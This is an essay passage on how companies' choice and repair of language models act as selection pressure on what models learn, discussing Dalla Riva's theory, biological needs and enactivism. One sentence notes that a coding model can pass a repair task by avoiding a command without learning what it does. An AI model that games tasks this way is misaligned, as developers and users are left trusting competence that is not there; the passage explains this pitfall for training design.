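Companies act as an outer loop by choosing among models and repairing their failures. *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) treats successive models as lineages. If later models inherit from earlier ones, differ from one another and spread according to their performance, selection favours those that preserve the distinctions the tests reward. Inheritance here could mean copying weights, data or training methods. The world the models have to track also changes as they spread, because models now write some of the text and code that later models must predict.

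Choosing among models conveys little information. If a company trains 16 versions and keeps the best, the choice provides at most four bits. Even a long series of such choices couldn't specify thousands of transition probabilities. But it could favour a training method that leads models to learn them, much as evolution favoured brains that learn.

Companies that choose by average benchmark score will prefer the policy with the gap over the even one. A rule that no model may be released if it fails any of 100 required tests would reject the policy with the gap every time. Such a rule comes close to a fatal penalty, but it covers only the failures that someone wrote a test for. Rejection is also milder than death, because developers can retrain the rejected model and keep most of what it learned.

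Repair, such as DeepSeek's practice of turning reported failures into training environments, puts more pressure on a specific weakness. If the policy with the gap went through this process, every report would concern the hundredth task, so that task would make up all of the new training tasks, up from 1 per cent of the original ones. Repair can thus push a model towards even competence across tasks without fatal penalties, because the tasks it fails become more common in later training.

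Developers can add tasks to correct only the failures they know about. An animal that misjudges a predator dies whether or not anyone finds out why. But if a coding model wrongly treats a command as keeping a backup, users may not discover the mistake until they need the backup, and they may never report it. The new tasks also have to test the missing fact, not just the case that revealed it. If the model can pass a task by avoiding the command, it will learn to avoid the command without learning what it does. Developers can therefore supply much of the pressure that survival does, but only if they look for failures.

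### What a stake of its own would add

In Dalla Riva's theory, a task counts for more if it is more frequent or has a greater effect on fitness. The mathematics is the same whether the payoff is a meal, a reward from a developer or the system's own survival. Two systems with the same payoffs in the same environment therefore need to preserve the same distinctions, even if only one of them can die and, as enactivists would argue, the information means something only to that system.

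Having a stake could still change which payoffs a system faces. The value of eucalyptus leaves to a koala depends on the koala's own condition, so as its body changes, it faces different tasks in the same world. Even a single need can create more than one task. Barton Anderson argued in 2015, as Dalla Riva reports, that an animal which perceives only whether its level of some resource is good or bad can't tell whether it has too little or too much. It needs to know which, because it should seek salt when it has too little and avoid it when it has too much. Replying to Anderson and other commentators in *Probing the interface theory of perception*, Hoffman, Singh and Prakash (2015) maintained that selection favours perceptions tuned to fitness. Anderson's argument is compatible with that view, since the direction of the imbalance affects fitness once the animal can act on it.

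Needs also give a system constant practice at predicting its own condition in one environment. Developers' collections of tasks often lack this practice, but developers could add it by writing tasks that depend on a machine's battery level. The advantage of needs is therefore in what they cover, not in the kind of knowledge they produce.

A user's request changes which outcomes count as good for a language model while the environment stays the same, as hunger does for an animal. Requests also cover a far wider range than bodily needs do. For example, a developer can easily write a task that depends on whether a large number is prime, which has no bearing on anything a koala needs.
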